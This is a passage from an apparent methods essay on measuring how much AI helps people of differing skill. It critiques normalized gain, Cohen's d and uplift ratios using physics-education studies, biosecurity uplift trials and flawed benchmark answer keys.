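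Smith and White reach a similar conclusion by algebra. If students lose no real knowledge, Hake's formula gives the share of unknown material that they learned, whatever their chance of guessing correctly. Researchers don't need to know that chance, which is useful when some of the wrong options are easy to rule out.

Guessing cancels out of g only if people guess equally well on both tests, and an AI could easily change that. Suppose someone knows 10% of the answers and scores 28% alone by guessing the rest. With an AI, they score 64% and never have to guess. The share of questions they can answer without luck has risen from 10% to 64%, which is 0.6 of the possible rise, but g calculated from the scores is 0.5. Blind guessing is unlikely to succeed at tasks like growing cells or writing a working program, so this advantage of g hardly matters for them.

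### Other patterns of help

An AI may not fix a constant share of people's failures. Four simple patterns give the following values of g for people with different starting scores:

| How the AI helps | Start at 10% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% | Start at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It fixes 70% of each person's failures | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| It adds 2 to the log-odds of success | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
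| It adds 10 points to each score | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| People copy its answers, 70% of which are right | 0.67 | 0.40 | −0.50 | −2.00 |

Log-odds are a common scale for test performance. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Adding 2 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. Someone who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. Multiplying by 7.4 gives 0.82, which corresponds to a score of 45%. The same increase in log-odds raises 50% to 88% and 90% to 98.5%.

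The person who started at 10% gained 35 points and the one who started at 90% gained less than nine, but the second person's g is more than twice as high. If m is the number that multiplies the odds, then:

g = p0(m − 1) / (1 − p0 + m × p0)

For a fixed boost in log-odds, g approaches 0 as the starting success rate approaches 0. Someone who goes from 1% to 7% is about seven times as likely to succeed, but has a g of only 0.06. For a hazardous task that almost no novice can do alone, g would make this kind of help look negligible.

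Item response theory, a standard statistical theory of testing, gives one reason to expect something like this pattern. It commonly treats the log-odds of a correct answer as depending on the gap between a person's ability and a question's difficulty. An AI that makes every question easier by the same amount would add a constant to the log-odds. *Dynamic Models of Learning and Education Measurement* (Bao, 2007) derives the same curve from a model in which students learn by connecting new ideas to ones they already have. They learn slowly at first because they have little to connect to, and slowly at the end because little is left to learn. Skilled AI users may have a similar advantage, since they know what to ask and can notice when an answer is wrong.

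For ordinary teaching, both this model and the constant-share model have some support. Pritchard and colleagues found that scores from two MIT physics classes fitted the constant-share model fairly well, while scores from the University of Minnesota lay about halfway between the two models. They suggest that the MIT students could rely more on memory because their lessons used questions like those on the test.

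Raw gains are equal in Pritchard and colleagues' model of a perfect tutor, who knows exactly what each student is missing and teaches only that. Every student then learns at the same speed until there is nothing left to learn. Pritchard and colleagues expected computer tutors to approach this as they improved. If they were right, raw gain would be the fair way to compare students who spent equal time with an AI tutor, and g would exaggerate the benefit for those who already knew most of the material.

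Copying has the opposite effect on g. If the AI scores 70%, someone who would score 10% alone gains 60 of a possible 90 points by copying it, but someone who would score 80% alone loses 10 points. Both values of g are accurate in a sense, because copying does help the novice and hurt the expert. But both values depend on the participant as well as the AI, so a developer could raise the average g just by recruiting weaker participants.

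Most experts wouldn't copy answers that were worse than their own. If they used the AI only when its answers were better overall, someone who started at 80% would stay there, and g would be 0 instead of −0.50. Normalized gain would still be highest for novices.

Post-test scores sometimes don't depend on starting scores in ordinary courses either. *Content Sequencing and its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* (2019) describes a randomized experiment with over 1,500 data points in which pre-test scores did not predict post-test scores. Dividing by the room left to improve therefore introduced a bias related to the pre-test instead of removing one. The pre-test may have failed to predict post-test scores because it was a poor measure of what students knew. An AI that does most of the task could produce the same result even with an excellent pre-test.

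So g can be higher for skilled people or for novices, depending on how they use the AI. It is higher for skilled people if users need their own knowledge to benefit from the AI, and higher for novices if everyone hands the task over to it. Two trials of the same model could therefore produce different results about who benefits most, for example if participants were told to check the AI's work in one and allowed to submit it unread in the other. Participants' habits can also differ without such instructions, as they did between the fractions experiment and Contractor and Reyes's essay trial.

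Researchers can check which pattern their data follow by plotting each person's raw gain against their starting score. If the AI fixes a constant share of failures, Bao's analysis implies a straight line that slopes down to zero at a perfect score. If people copy an AI that scores 70%, the line reaches zero at 70% and goes negative above that. A constant boost of 2 in log-odds produces a hump that peaks at a gain of 46 points for people who start at about 27%. Telling these shapes apart requires participants with a wide range of starting scores, which a trial that recruits only novices doesn't have.

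## Whether the gain depends on starting skill

Physics education researchers have argued for two decades about whether students with higher pre-test scores also have higher normalized gains. Hake found almost none (+0.02) when he measured the correlation and cited this in defense of g, but several later studies of university courses have found a positive correlation. The same question comes up in AI trials whenever beginners and experts use the same assistant.

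### The correlation in physics classes

Coletta and Phillips (2005), in *Interpreting FCI scores*, looked at students in interactive mechanics courses at four universities. At three of them, students who scored higher on the pre-test also tended to have a higher g. The same was true of class averages, which covered 2,948 students in 38 classes. A later paper gives the correlation as 0.33. These findings cast doubt on Hake's result, although they were not an exact repeat of his test because his survey had mixed traditional courses with interactive ones.

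The strongest attack on g came from researchers who wanted to replace it with Cohen's d, the usual measure of change in education research outside physics. Cohen's d divides the rise in the average score by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores are spread:

d = (average post-test − average pre-test) / standard deviation

The standard deviation used in d combines the spread of scores on the two tests. If a class rises from 40% to 55% and the standard deviation is 20 points, d is 0.75 and g is 0.25.

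*A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d* (Nissen, Talbot and colleagues, 2016; published in a physics education journal in 2018) uses data from 4,551 students in 89 physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics courses at 17 American institutions. A course's normalized gain, g, correlated with its average pre-test score at 0.43. The correlation for d was −0.11, which could have been due to chance. Nissen and colleagues concluded that g is biased in favour of groups that start with higher scores, and recommended that researchers stop using it in any form.

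They also showed that the choice of measure could change a conclusion about fairness. They compared men with women in 43 courses, and men had the higher average pre-test score in 41. Men had the larger g in 33 courses but the larger d in only 22. Suppose men in a course rise from 40% to 60% and women from 30% to 50%. Both groups gain 20 points, so the gap between them stays the same, and d is the same for both if their scores are equally spread. But g is 0.33 for the men and 0.29 for the women. Whether the course treated both groups equally depends on whether equality means equal points or equal shares of the room left to improve, which can't be decided statistically.

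These results differ from Hake's because raw gains were related differently to pre-test scores. In his survey, classes that started higher gained fewer points (a correlation of −0.49), and dividing by the room left to improve cancelled this out. In the 89 courses, raw gains hardly depended on pre-test scores (+0.11), so dividing by the room left to improve made g larger for the courses that started higher, since they had less room.

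Some of the evidence against g is weaker than it looks, though. Nissen and colleagues found that d, the average pre-test score and the spread of pre-test scores together accounted for 92% of the variation in g, and took this as a sign that pre-test differences distort g. But g equals d times the standard deviation, divided by the room left to improve, so those three quantities would account for nearly all of the variation even if g were the better measure.

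Calling the gain biased also assumes that well-prepared students don't really learn a larger share of what they don't yet know. Nissen and colleagues themselves point out that prior achievement strongly predicts later achievement. If better-prepared students do learn more, an accurate measure of learning should correlate with pre-test scores, so the near-zero correlation for d doesn't show that d is accurate.

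Cohen's d would have a different problem in an AI trial, because it depends on how much participants' scores vary. A 10-point rise gives a d of 2 if the standard deviation is 5 points and 0.5 if it is 20. Untrained novices often get nearly identical low scores on a hard task, so d could make a small improvement look huge.

### Whether reasoning ability explains it

Defenders of g accept the correlation but attribute it to a third factor, students' reasoning ability, rather than to the pre-test score itself. Coletta, Phillips and Steinert (2007), in *Interpreting force concept inventory scores*, argue that students who reason well learn more physics in high school, which raises their pre-test scores, and then learn more in the university course, which raises their g.

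There is good evidence that ability matters. Among 292 students at Loyola Marymount University, normalized gain (g) had a correlation of 0.46 with scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test. Among 335 students at a high school in Maine, the correlation was 0.57. Earlier results with Lawson's test of scientific reasoning were similar. The top quarter of students on that test had an average g above 0.6, and the bottom quarter had an average below 0.3. A fitted curve gives an estimated g of about 0.35 for a class with an average SAT score of 1100 and about 0.7 for a class with an average of 1400. This difference is larger than the one Hake found between interactive teaching and lectures.

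They also cite data on 12,000 high school students, for whom the correlation between g and pre-test scores was 0.00. This fits their explanation, since many high school students have not yet taken a physics course in which to show their ability. However, the figure came from a private communication, so other researchers can't easily check it.

*Why normalized gain should continue to be used* (Coletta and Steinert, 2020) makes the same argument directly against Nissen and colleagues, accusing them of omitted variable bias, which means crediting one factor with the effect of another that the analysis left out. The paper gives five examples in which careful analysis showed no bias in g, and argues that d is less informative than g about how effective teaching is.

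Data from a large study can be used to test how much of the correlation can be explained by ability. In *Beyond normalized gain*, Christman, Miller and Stewart (2024) analyzed nine years of results from 4,409 students in a mechanics course at one university in the eastern United States. They had each student's percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT or ACT. The correlation between g and the pre-test was 0.43, the same as in the 89 courses, and the correlation between g and the mathematics percentile was 0.39. The pre-test and the mathematics percentile had a correlation of 0.30.

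From these three numbers we can estimate the correlation between g and the pre-test among students with equal mathematics scores:

(0.43 − 0.39 × 0.30) / √((1 − 0.39²)(1 − 0.30²)) ≈ 0.36

So mathematical ability explains only a small part of the original correlation of 0.43 between g and the pre-test. A better measure of reasoning might explain more. To remove the correlation completely, it would have to correlate at about 0.66 with both g and the pre-test, if the two correlations were equal. Lawson's test correlated with g at about 0.54 in the 2007 study, so it would need a correlation of about 0.8 with the pre-test. That is possible but seems unlikely, so the omitted variable is probably only part of the explanation, at least at this university.

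Even if reasoning ability fully explained the link between starting skill and g, g would still be a poor way to compare different groups, because a class of strong students would have a higher g than a class of weak students under the same teaching. Coletta and Steinert accept this and advise interpreting g alongside a measure of the students' abilities. They say that ability may affect a class's gain more than the teaching does. The two sides therefore disagree about which statistic to report but agree that it can't be interpreted alone.

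The gain in an AI trial might depend on people's skill at using AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) reports an experiment in which 667 people solved reasoning problems with and without an AI. The study found that the ability to solve problems alone and the ability to solve them with an AI were separate traits. People who were better at inferring what others know and think did better with the AI, but not when they worked alone. A pre-test without AI can't measure the ability to solve problems with one, so two groups with identical starting scores could still have quite different gains.

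### A curve instead of a single number

Christman and colleagues found that d, like g, failed to correct for how well prepared students were. Both measures rose every spring and fell every autumn, along with the raw scores. Spring students were better prepared than autumn students, mostly because many of the autumn students had needed extra mathematics before taking the course. The teaching was the same in both seasons, and the university assigned instructors more or less at random, so a measure that corrected for preparation would have shown no seasonal pattern.

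Their alternative is to plot the average post-test score for students at each pre-test score, which they call a conceptual growth curve. If g were the same for everybody, the curve would be a straight line ending at 100% on both tests. The real curve was below this line for students with very low pre-test scores and above it for those with high ones.

The difference could reverse a judgement about two classes. The class with the lowest pre-test average rose from 15% to 25%, for a g of 0.12. The class with the highest rose from 32% to 48%, for a g of 0.24, so it seems to have been twice as successful. But the curve predicts 37% for students who start at 15%, and 67% for students who start at 32%. The weaker class fell short of its prediction by 12 points and the stronger class by 19. (Both shortfalls are a little too large, because the curve bends, and its height at a class's average is greater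 than the average height for the students in it.)

The same method changed a comparison with another university, whose students started at about 43.5% and had a g of about 0.52. The local course had a g of only 0.36, which disappointed its staff. According to the curve, its g would have been 0.57 if its students had also started at 43.5%. Christman and colleagues note that without the other university's curve, nobody can calculate how its course would have done with the local students.

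In an AI trial, researchers could draw one curve for people with the AI and another for the control group. The vertical distance between the curves at any starting score would be the uplift for people who start there. Christman and colleagues compared two versions of their course in a similar way. One version had paid undergraduate assistants in every laboratory session, and its students scored about 5 points higher on the post-test, on average, after adjustment for preparation. In the curves, this advantage nearly vanished among the best-prepared students and was absent among those with extremely low pre-test scores.

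Zu (2026), in *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial-Achievement Spectrum*, keeps g but shows how it varies with starting score. Zu divides the average g of students at each starting score by the average g of the whole class. A value of 1.5 means that those students' average g is 50% higher than the class average. Suppose that, by starting score, the lowest third of a class has an average g of 0.2, the middle third 0.4 and the top third 0.6. The class average is 0.4, and the values are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. A second class in which everyone had a g of 0.4 would have the same average, but all of its values would be 1. Zu warns that whether equal values are fair depends on what one thinks fairness requires.

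Burkholder, Walsh and Holmes (2020) raised a more basic statistical objection in *Examination of quantitative methods for analyzing data from concept inventories*. They argued that the normalized gains of classes roughly follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with so many extreme values that it has no true average or standard deviation. An average g over many classes would then be meaningless, so they recommended multiple regression instead. Defenders of g replied in 2023 that this argument relied on unreasonable assumptions, and showed that gains from 114 classes taught by six instructors followed a normal distribution. The reply is convincing for class averages, since classes rarely start near 100%. It is less convincing for individual experts, who may start so close to 100% that a small drop gives an extreme g, as when someone who falls from 97% to 91% has a g of −2.

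### Who gains most from AI

Studies of AI at work often report that less skilled people gain the most. This usually means they gain the most points, which would happen even if g were the same for everyone.

The synergy experiment by Riedl and Weidmann shows why it is hard to tell whether g depends on starting skill. GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, raised it by 23. People with less ability improved more, but people with more ability still scored higher with AI. This pattern would appear if g were constant, but also if g were somewhat higher for people with more ability. To distinguish these two cases, we would need scores with and without AI at each level of ability.

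*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group, is probably the best-known source for the idea that AI narrows gaps in skill. In one half of the experiment, 385 consultants first invented a drink and planned its launch in a short task they did alone. They then developed a new shoe, and the researchers randomly gave some of them GPT-4. Graders scored the work from 1 to 10. On the shoe task, the control group averaged 4.4, consultants with GPT-4 averaged 5.7, and those who also got a short introduction to using it averaged 5.9. Among those with GPT-4, the lower-scoring half on the drink task improved more between tasks than the higher-scoring half.

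That comparison is weak evidence that the AI helped them more. The drink task predicted later performance poorly. Across the whole experiment, a consultant who scored one point higher on it scored only about 0.17 points higher on the shoe task, after allowing for who had the AI. Most of the difference between the two halves would therefore have disappeared without AI, as people with unusually bad or good first scores moved back toward the average. Comparing each half with the same half of the control group would be better.

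The other 373 consultants worked on a business problem that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. The right answer was found by 84.5% of the consultants without AI, about 71% of those with GPT-4, and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the introduction. So g was −0.9 with GPT-4 alone and −1.6 with the introduction added. These values are so low because the consultants had little room to improve.

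Other studies discussed in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* differ on who benefits from AI. In a study of customer support, AI mainly helped the less skilled workers. On law school exams, weak students improved greatly with AI and strong ones got worse. Among small-business owners in Kenya, by contrast, strong performers benefited from AI advice and weak performers tended to do worse when they followed it. The tasks differ in that a student can hand in what the AI writes, while a business owner has to choose which advice to follow and carry it out.

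Few trials on hazardous subjects separate people by expertise. An early one, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), tested 100 biology experts and students with either GPT-4 and the internet or the internet alone. On a 10-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and said it was too small to be conclusive. The discussion post *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability* quotes these figures, but its title goes further than OpenAI's conclusion, since a trial can miss a real effect of this size.

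GPT-4 is long out of date, so these amounts are a poor guide to the models people use now. The direction is still interesting, because the experts gained more than the students even in raw points. Normalized gain would probably widen the difference. For example, if the experts had averaged 6 out of 10 without AI and the students 4, g would be 0.22 for the experts and 0.04 for the students. The experts' gain would then be five times the students', compared with three and a half times in raw points.

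Novices have gained much more from recent models, at least on computer-based tasks. In the 2026 trial by Zhang and colleagues, AI made novices about four times as accurate on biology problems. The trial had scores for four of the test sets from experts who had used only the internet, and novices with AI beat them on three. This shows that starting skill can matter very little once the AI does most of a task. It doesn't show that novices gained more than experts would have, because the experts worked without AI. The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices did with them, so some novices were making the results worse.

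Experts may have more to gain from AI than their expertise suggests, because on a very hard test they have nearly as much room to improve as beginners do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a test of specialized laboratory troubleshooting on which virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while the best AI model scored 43.8%. A virologist who scored 22.1% alone and then adopted the model's answers would have a g of 0.28.

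Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Full experts might mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. These are reasonable guesses, not trial results. If they are right, raw gains would be largest for people with intermediate starting skill, as happens when an AI adds a constant amount to the log-odds of success. Scores would also miss much of what experts get from AI, since an expert who does the same work in half the time has a g of 0.

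No published trial appears to measure how much AI helps experts with practical laboratory work. The eight-week laboratory trial and the pilot at Los Alamos both recruited only novices.

### Equal gains and unequal danger

Suppose we did know that an AI had the same g for novices and experts. It still wouldn't follow that it added the same amount of danger in both groups. A real project usually has many steps, and a test often measures something closer to one of them. Imagine a project with ten steps, all of which must succeed, where success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next:

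| Group | Success at each step, without and with AI | g at each step | Success at the whole project | Added chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 50% → 75% | 0.50 | 0.1% → 5.6% | 5.5 points |
| Experts | 90% → 95% | 0.50 | 35% → 60% | 25 points |
| Experts, smaller gain | 90% → 92% | 0.20 | 35% → 43% | 8.6 points |

With the same g at each step, the experts' chance of finishing rises by more than four times as many points as the novices'. It rises more than the novices' even when the experts' g is only 0.2 and the novices' is 0.5. The raw gains on a single step are just as misleading, since in the last row the experts gain 2 points at each step and the novices gain 25.

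The example leaves out that people with time and materials can often repeat a failed step, that steps differ in difficulty, and that an AI may help with only some of them. But when many steps must all go right, a small improvement in people who are already reliable can matter more than a large improvement in people who are not.

Chan and colleagues similarly conclude that governments and other well-resourced groups may gain relatively little from AI because they can already do so much. But a modest improvement could still matter more when these groups also have specialists, private data and advanced laboratories. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* separates two effects of AI agents that can run specialized biology software. The agents make the software usable for novices, and they let experts create and test many more designs. A test built around tasks that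 experts can already do would measure the gain for novices but miss most of the gain for experts.

The size of each group also matters, because there are far more novices than experts. If ten novices attempted the project in the table for every expert who did, the AI would add 0.55 expected successes among the novices and 0.25 among the experts with the larger gain. The novices would account for most of the added danger, even though each one still had a poor chance of success. This is one reason to worry about novices, and OpenAI's promise about biological threats refers specifically to them. A success might also do more harm in one group than in the other, and neither g nor any other test score measures that.

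A company or regulator therefore has to combine the uplift for each group with separate estimates of how many people are in it, how likely they are to try, and what they could do if they succeeded. These estimates are very uncertain, but the calculation can't be done at all with only a single g for everyone in a trial, because it doesn't show how much each group gained.

### Reporting results by starting level

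A single g also depends on whom the researchers recruited. Suppose an assistant has a g of 0.2 for novices, who start at 10%, and 0.6 for trained practitioners, who start at 60%. In a trial with 80% novices, the average score rises from 20% to 39.2%, so g for the whole group is 0.24. In a trial with 80% practitioners, the average rises from 50% to 72.8%, so g is 0.46. The assistant seems almost twice as helpful in the second trial, although its g for novices and its g for practitioners are the same in both.

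Trials should therefore report results separately for people who start at different levels, as Chan and colleagues recommend. For each level, a report should give the number of people, the average scores with and without AI, and the uncertainty in the difference. Readers could then calculate g, the raw difference or an uplift ratio, and combine the groups in proportions that fit the threat they have in mind.

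Researchers can define skill levels by a pre-test or by training, such as no biology, a degree in biology, or years of laboratory work. Training is a cruder measure, but a degree doesn't change from day to day as a test score does, so it avoids the problem in the consulting experiment. A pre-test is better for drawing a curve. Zu shows that group gain and mean individual gain are identical among people with the same starting score, so a pre-test also removes an ambiguity in g. Navarrete and colleagues warn that measurement error can still create a false link between starting scores and individual gains. A sloping line of individual gains therefore isn't enough to show that an AI favours one group.

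Splitting people by starting skill makes each estimate less precise. If 150 people are divided into three levels and two conditions, each cell has only 25 people. For a task that about half of them complete, the estimated difference between conditions at each level would have a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. Christman and colleagues drew their curve using data from over 4,000 students. A small trial might do better with two levels than three, or with a regression that uses everyone's data to estimate how uplift changes with starting skill. Researchers should choose the levels before they see the results, because with enough ways to divide 150 people, some group will appear to benefit by luck. They should also randomize within each level, so that the AI group doesn't end up with most of the experts.

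For readers who want one number, Christman and colleagues propose a post-test score corrected to a standard starting point. They suggest a pre-test score of 35% and a mathematics score at the 80th percentile, which would give their own course a post-test average of about 65%. AI researchers could agree on two such starting points for a given test, one for a typical novice and one for a typical practitioner, and report the expected scores at each point with and without the AI. This would work only if the trial had recruited people near both points.

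## Where the ceiling and the floor break the measure

Even when everyone in a trial starts at the same level, g depends on the maximum score in its denominator. Most of the examples so far have used 100% as that maximum. But some tests are so easy that people reach 100% before they have shown all they can do, and others contain mistakes that put 100% out of reach. A task can also be so hard that nearly everyone fails it with or without the AI.

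### Tests that are too easy

Suppose one AI assistant raises novices' scores on a hard biology test from 20% to 60%, and a better one raises them from 20% to 90%. On an easier test, where the same novices start at 60%, both assistants might raise scores to 100%. Normalized gain would then be 1, the maximum, for both assistants, because the test had no questions hard enough to reveal the difference between them.

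This ceiling effect is worst for people who start near the top, whose g is already erratic. Someone with a perfect pre-test score has no g, because the formula divides by zero. Researchers usually have to leave such people out, and in an uplift trial the people left out would be the experts.

A low pre-test score doesn't rule out a ceiling, because a test that is hard for novices alone may be easy for novices with an AI. If the AI can answer 95% of the questions, everyone can score 95% by copying. AI developers have had this problem with their own tests. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, partly because leading models already scored above 90% on a popular older test. According to a post from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, companies used to cite models' poor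 scores on biology tests as evidence that the models didn't pose a biological risk. Models now beat experts on most of those tests, which removes that evidence of safety but doesn't show that the models are dangerous.

### Questions that nobody can get right

The attainable maximum can be below 100% because some questions are unclear or have the wrong official answer. Suppose one question in ten is faulty, so nobody can score above 90%. If an AI raises someone from 80% to 88%, the usual formula gives a g of 8/20, or 0.4. But the person gained 8 of the 10 points available, so g should be 0.8.

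The error grows with people's starting scores. On the same test, a rise from 10% to 20% gives a g of 0.11 with the usual maximum and 0.125 with the correct one. Faulty questions therefore matter little in a trial of novices, but they can hide much of the help that an AI gives experts. An expert who scores 90% on this test without the AI would have a g of 0 however good the AI was.

Humanity's Last Exam, one of the eight tests in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, is a well-documented case. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the research company FutureHouse found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions had incorrect or misleading answers, judging by published research. The exam's developers later did their own check and put the figure at 18%. Even at that lower rate, a perfect biologist would score only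 about 82%.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions with the help of subject experts and AI models. They accepted 668 as they stood, revised 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. Some of the revisions fixed flaws smaller than a wrong answer. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the problem or the official answer had been wrong.

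The developers' selection method probably made this worse. They gave each question to several AI models and kept it only if the models failed. A question with a wrong official answer passes this filter easily, because a model that answers it correctly appears to fail. Expert reviewers then had to catch the mistake, but The Decoder reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. A hazardous-knowledge test built by keeping the questions that AI models get wrong could have the same problem.

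Other tests have similar faults. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions from the same exam had incorrect or physically impossible official answers. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) describes an audit of BixBench, a test of biological data analysis. Some of its questions depended on unstated rules about which samples to leave out, and in some cases the official analysis reproduced the official answer without answering the question. Tests written for people can have errors too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found two wrong answers in the key to a 25-question multiple-choice high school statistics exam.

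Removing faulty questions and recalculating both scores is safer than replacing 100% in the formula with the attainable maximum. An AI that has seen the official answers during training may reproduce the wrong ones, and its users could then score above the supposed maximum. People can also find the answers themselves. A few participants in the trial by Zhang and colleagues found questions from Humanity's Last Exam posted in full online, and the researchers stopped using that test early.

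### The AI's own score as the maximum

When people take a test with an AI, what the AI can score alone may seem a more natural maximum than 100%. A similar idea comes from research on weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker AI model supervises the training of a stronger one. The weaker model stands in for humans who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI introduced a measure for this called performance gap recovered:

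performance gap recovered = (strong model after weak supervision − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

This is the same fraction as g, except that the maximum is the best the strong model could do with good training data. For an uplift trial, the equivalent would be:

share of the AI's lead captured = (person with AI − person alone) / (AI alone − person alone)

The choice of maximum can greatly change normalized gain. On a test about human pathogens, novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues scored 10.4% with only the internet and 41.3% with AI. The AI models averaged 41.1% alone. With a maximum of 100%, normalized gain is 0.34, which Hake would have called medium. With the models' average as the maximum, it is 1.01, meaning that AI helped the novices close the entire gap between their internet-only score and that average. They would have closed less of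 the gap to the best available model, which outscored assisted novices on most of the tests.

The share of the AI's lead that participants capture isolates how well they use the AI, so it could help researchers decide whether participants need more training, but it is a poor measure of danger. Suppose a weak AI that scores 30% alone takes novices from 10% to 30%, while a strong one that scores 80% alone takes them from 10% to 60%. The novices capture all of the weak AI's lead but only 71% of the strong one's, even though the strong one raised their score by 50 points and the weak one by 20.

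The AI's score isn't a true maximum, because a person and an AI can correct each other's mistakes. On Humanity's Last Exam, assisted novices scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with the AI helped, though the questions that participants found online might also have contributed. For experts who already do better than the AI, the denominator is negative and the result isn't meaningful. On manual tasks, a chatbot has no score alone, so normalized gain can't be calculated.

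### Work with no top score

Much technical work has no maximum. A program can always run faster, and a laboratory can usually produce more. Suppose novices make 2 grams of a harmless substance without an AI and 6 grams with one. If the researchers set the maximum at 10 grams, g is 0.5. If they set it at 100 grams, g is 0.04. The uplift ratio is 3 in both cases because its calculation doesn't use a maximum.

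Expert ratings have a maximum, but often only because someone chose to stop the scale at 10. If graders almost never give a 10, g will be too low for the reasons described above. Graders also differ in how generous they are near the top, so a rise from 8 to 9 in one trial may be a much bigger improvement than the same rise in another.

Researchers can avoid the problem by setting a pass mark and counting the people who reach it. The maximum is then 100% of participants, which is a real limit. But g then depends on the pass mark they choose. In the eight-week laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of harmless virus required for success to a fifth of the original, because they could supply participants with only small amounts of one material. They made the change after the trial ended but before they knew which participants had used AI, so they couldn't have been trying to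 favour one group. A different pass mark could still have produced a different g from the same samples.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the report on the Los Alamos pilot, recommends choosing the outcome from an explicit description of the threat. If the worry is that someone might complete a procedure at all, recording success or failure is enough. If the person would need a certain quantity, researchers should measure the yield of a harmless substitute. A pass mark chosen this way has a justification that a round number on a rating scale lacks.

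### When every step has to succeed

Scoring a whole project as a success or failure creates another difficulty when every step has to succeed, as in the earlier example with ten steps. Suppose again that an AI raises the chance of success at each step from 50% to 75%, so g is 0.5 at every step. If the steps are independent, multiplying their chances gives these results for projects of different lengths:

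| Number of steps | Finish without AI | Finish with AI | g for the project | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 25% | 56% | 0.42 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 13% | 42% | 0.34 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 3% | 24% | 0.21 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.6% | 0.06 | 58 |

The AI gives the same help at each step in every row, but as the project gets longer, g falls toward zero and the uplift ratio grows without limit. With five steps, the effect looks small if only g is reported and enormous if only the ratio is. Neither number can be compared across projects of different lengths.

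*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* models cyberattacks with this kind of multiplication, but it uses the chance that each phase succeeds given that the earlier ones did, so the phases don't have to be independent. It also allows for alternatives, where an attacker needs only one of several methods to work. Alternatives have the opposite effect on g. If either of two independent methods is enough, and the AI raises the chance of each from 50% to 75%, the chance that at least one works rises from 75% to 94%, so g is 0.75, compared with 0.42 when both have to work.

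Trials that allow different numbers of attempts can report different values of g for an equally helpful AI. If attempts are independent, an AI with a g of 0.5 when people get one attempt has a g of 0.75 when they get two, because it halves the chance of failing each attempt and so quarters the chance of failing both.

### The Los Alamos pilot

The Los Alamos pilot is a small example of how much these choices matter. The researchers randomly assigned its ten novices to two groups of five, one with OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other with only the internet. Everyone attempted a routine, harmless three-day procedure with bacteria, in which each day's work depended on success the day before.

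One of the five people in the control arm finished on the first attempt, compared with three of the five with AI, which gives a g of 0.5 and an uplift ratio of 3. But if the AI had no effect and four of the ten people were going to finish anyway, random assignment would put at least three of them in the AI group about a quarter of the time. Most of the failures came on the second day. One of the four control participants who reached it succeeded, and so did three of the five with AI.

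The report's text is inconsistent about the control arm's results after a second attempt. It states that one more person succeeded, which would make two of five, but gives the total as three of five. The table of individual results seems to explain the discrepancy. Two more control participants got through the final day, but a laboratory test did not confirm that one of them had made the intended product. One of the four people who finished with AI also failed this test.

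The value of g depends on which successes we count. If we count everyone who got through the final day, three of five people succeeded without AI and four of five with it, so g is 0.5. If we count only confirmed successes, the totals are two and three, and g is 0.33. If we count the two control successes implied by the text and all four finishers in the AI group, g is 0.67. With five people in each group, counting one person differently can double g.

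Romero-Severson and colleagues judged that their task had low "resolving power", because people without AI could mostly complete it. They wanted a task that almost nobody in the control arm could do. But an expert gave brief guidance to participants who got stuck, so the task may have been harder than the results suggest.

If researchers did find a task that nobody could do without AI, g would add no information, because with a starting score of zero it equals the success rate of the people with AI. The uplift ratio would be undefined, because it would divide by zero. The people with AI might also all fail, and researchers would then learn no more from the trial than from one in which everybody succeeds.

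### The eight-week laboratory trial

The trial by Hong and colleagues had the opposite problem. The 77 novices with AI and the 76 without it had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to complete five tasks, with no instructions on how to do the work. The main result was the proportion of people who completed all three tasks in the core sequence. Only four people with AI and five without it did.

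The researchers had expected far more successes, planning for completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it, which would have given a g of 0.27. Experts and skilled forecasters in a companion survey expected 27% and 12%. Because the control arm's completion rate was so low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks with AI.

At this floor, g can make a trial look more conclusive than it is. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet to 7 points in favour of AI. Dividing by the room left to improve gives a g between roughly −0.11 and 0.07, which could be mistaken for strong evidence that the AI hardly matters. But the interval for the uplift ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the same data are compatible with the AI cutting the number of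 people who finished by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

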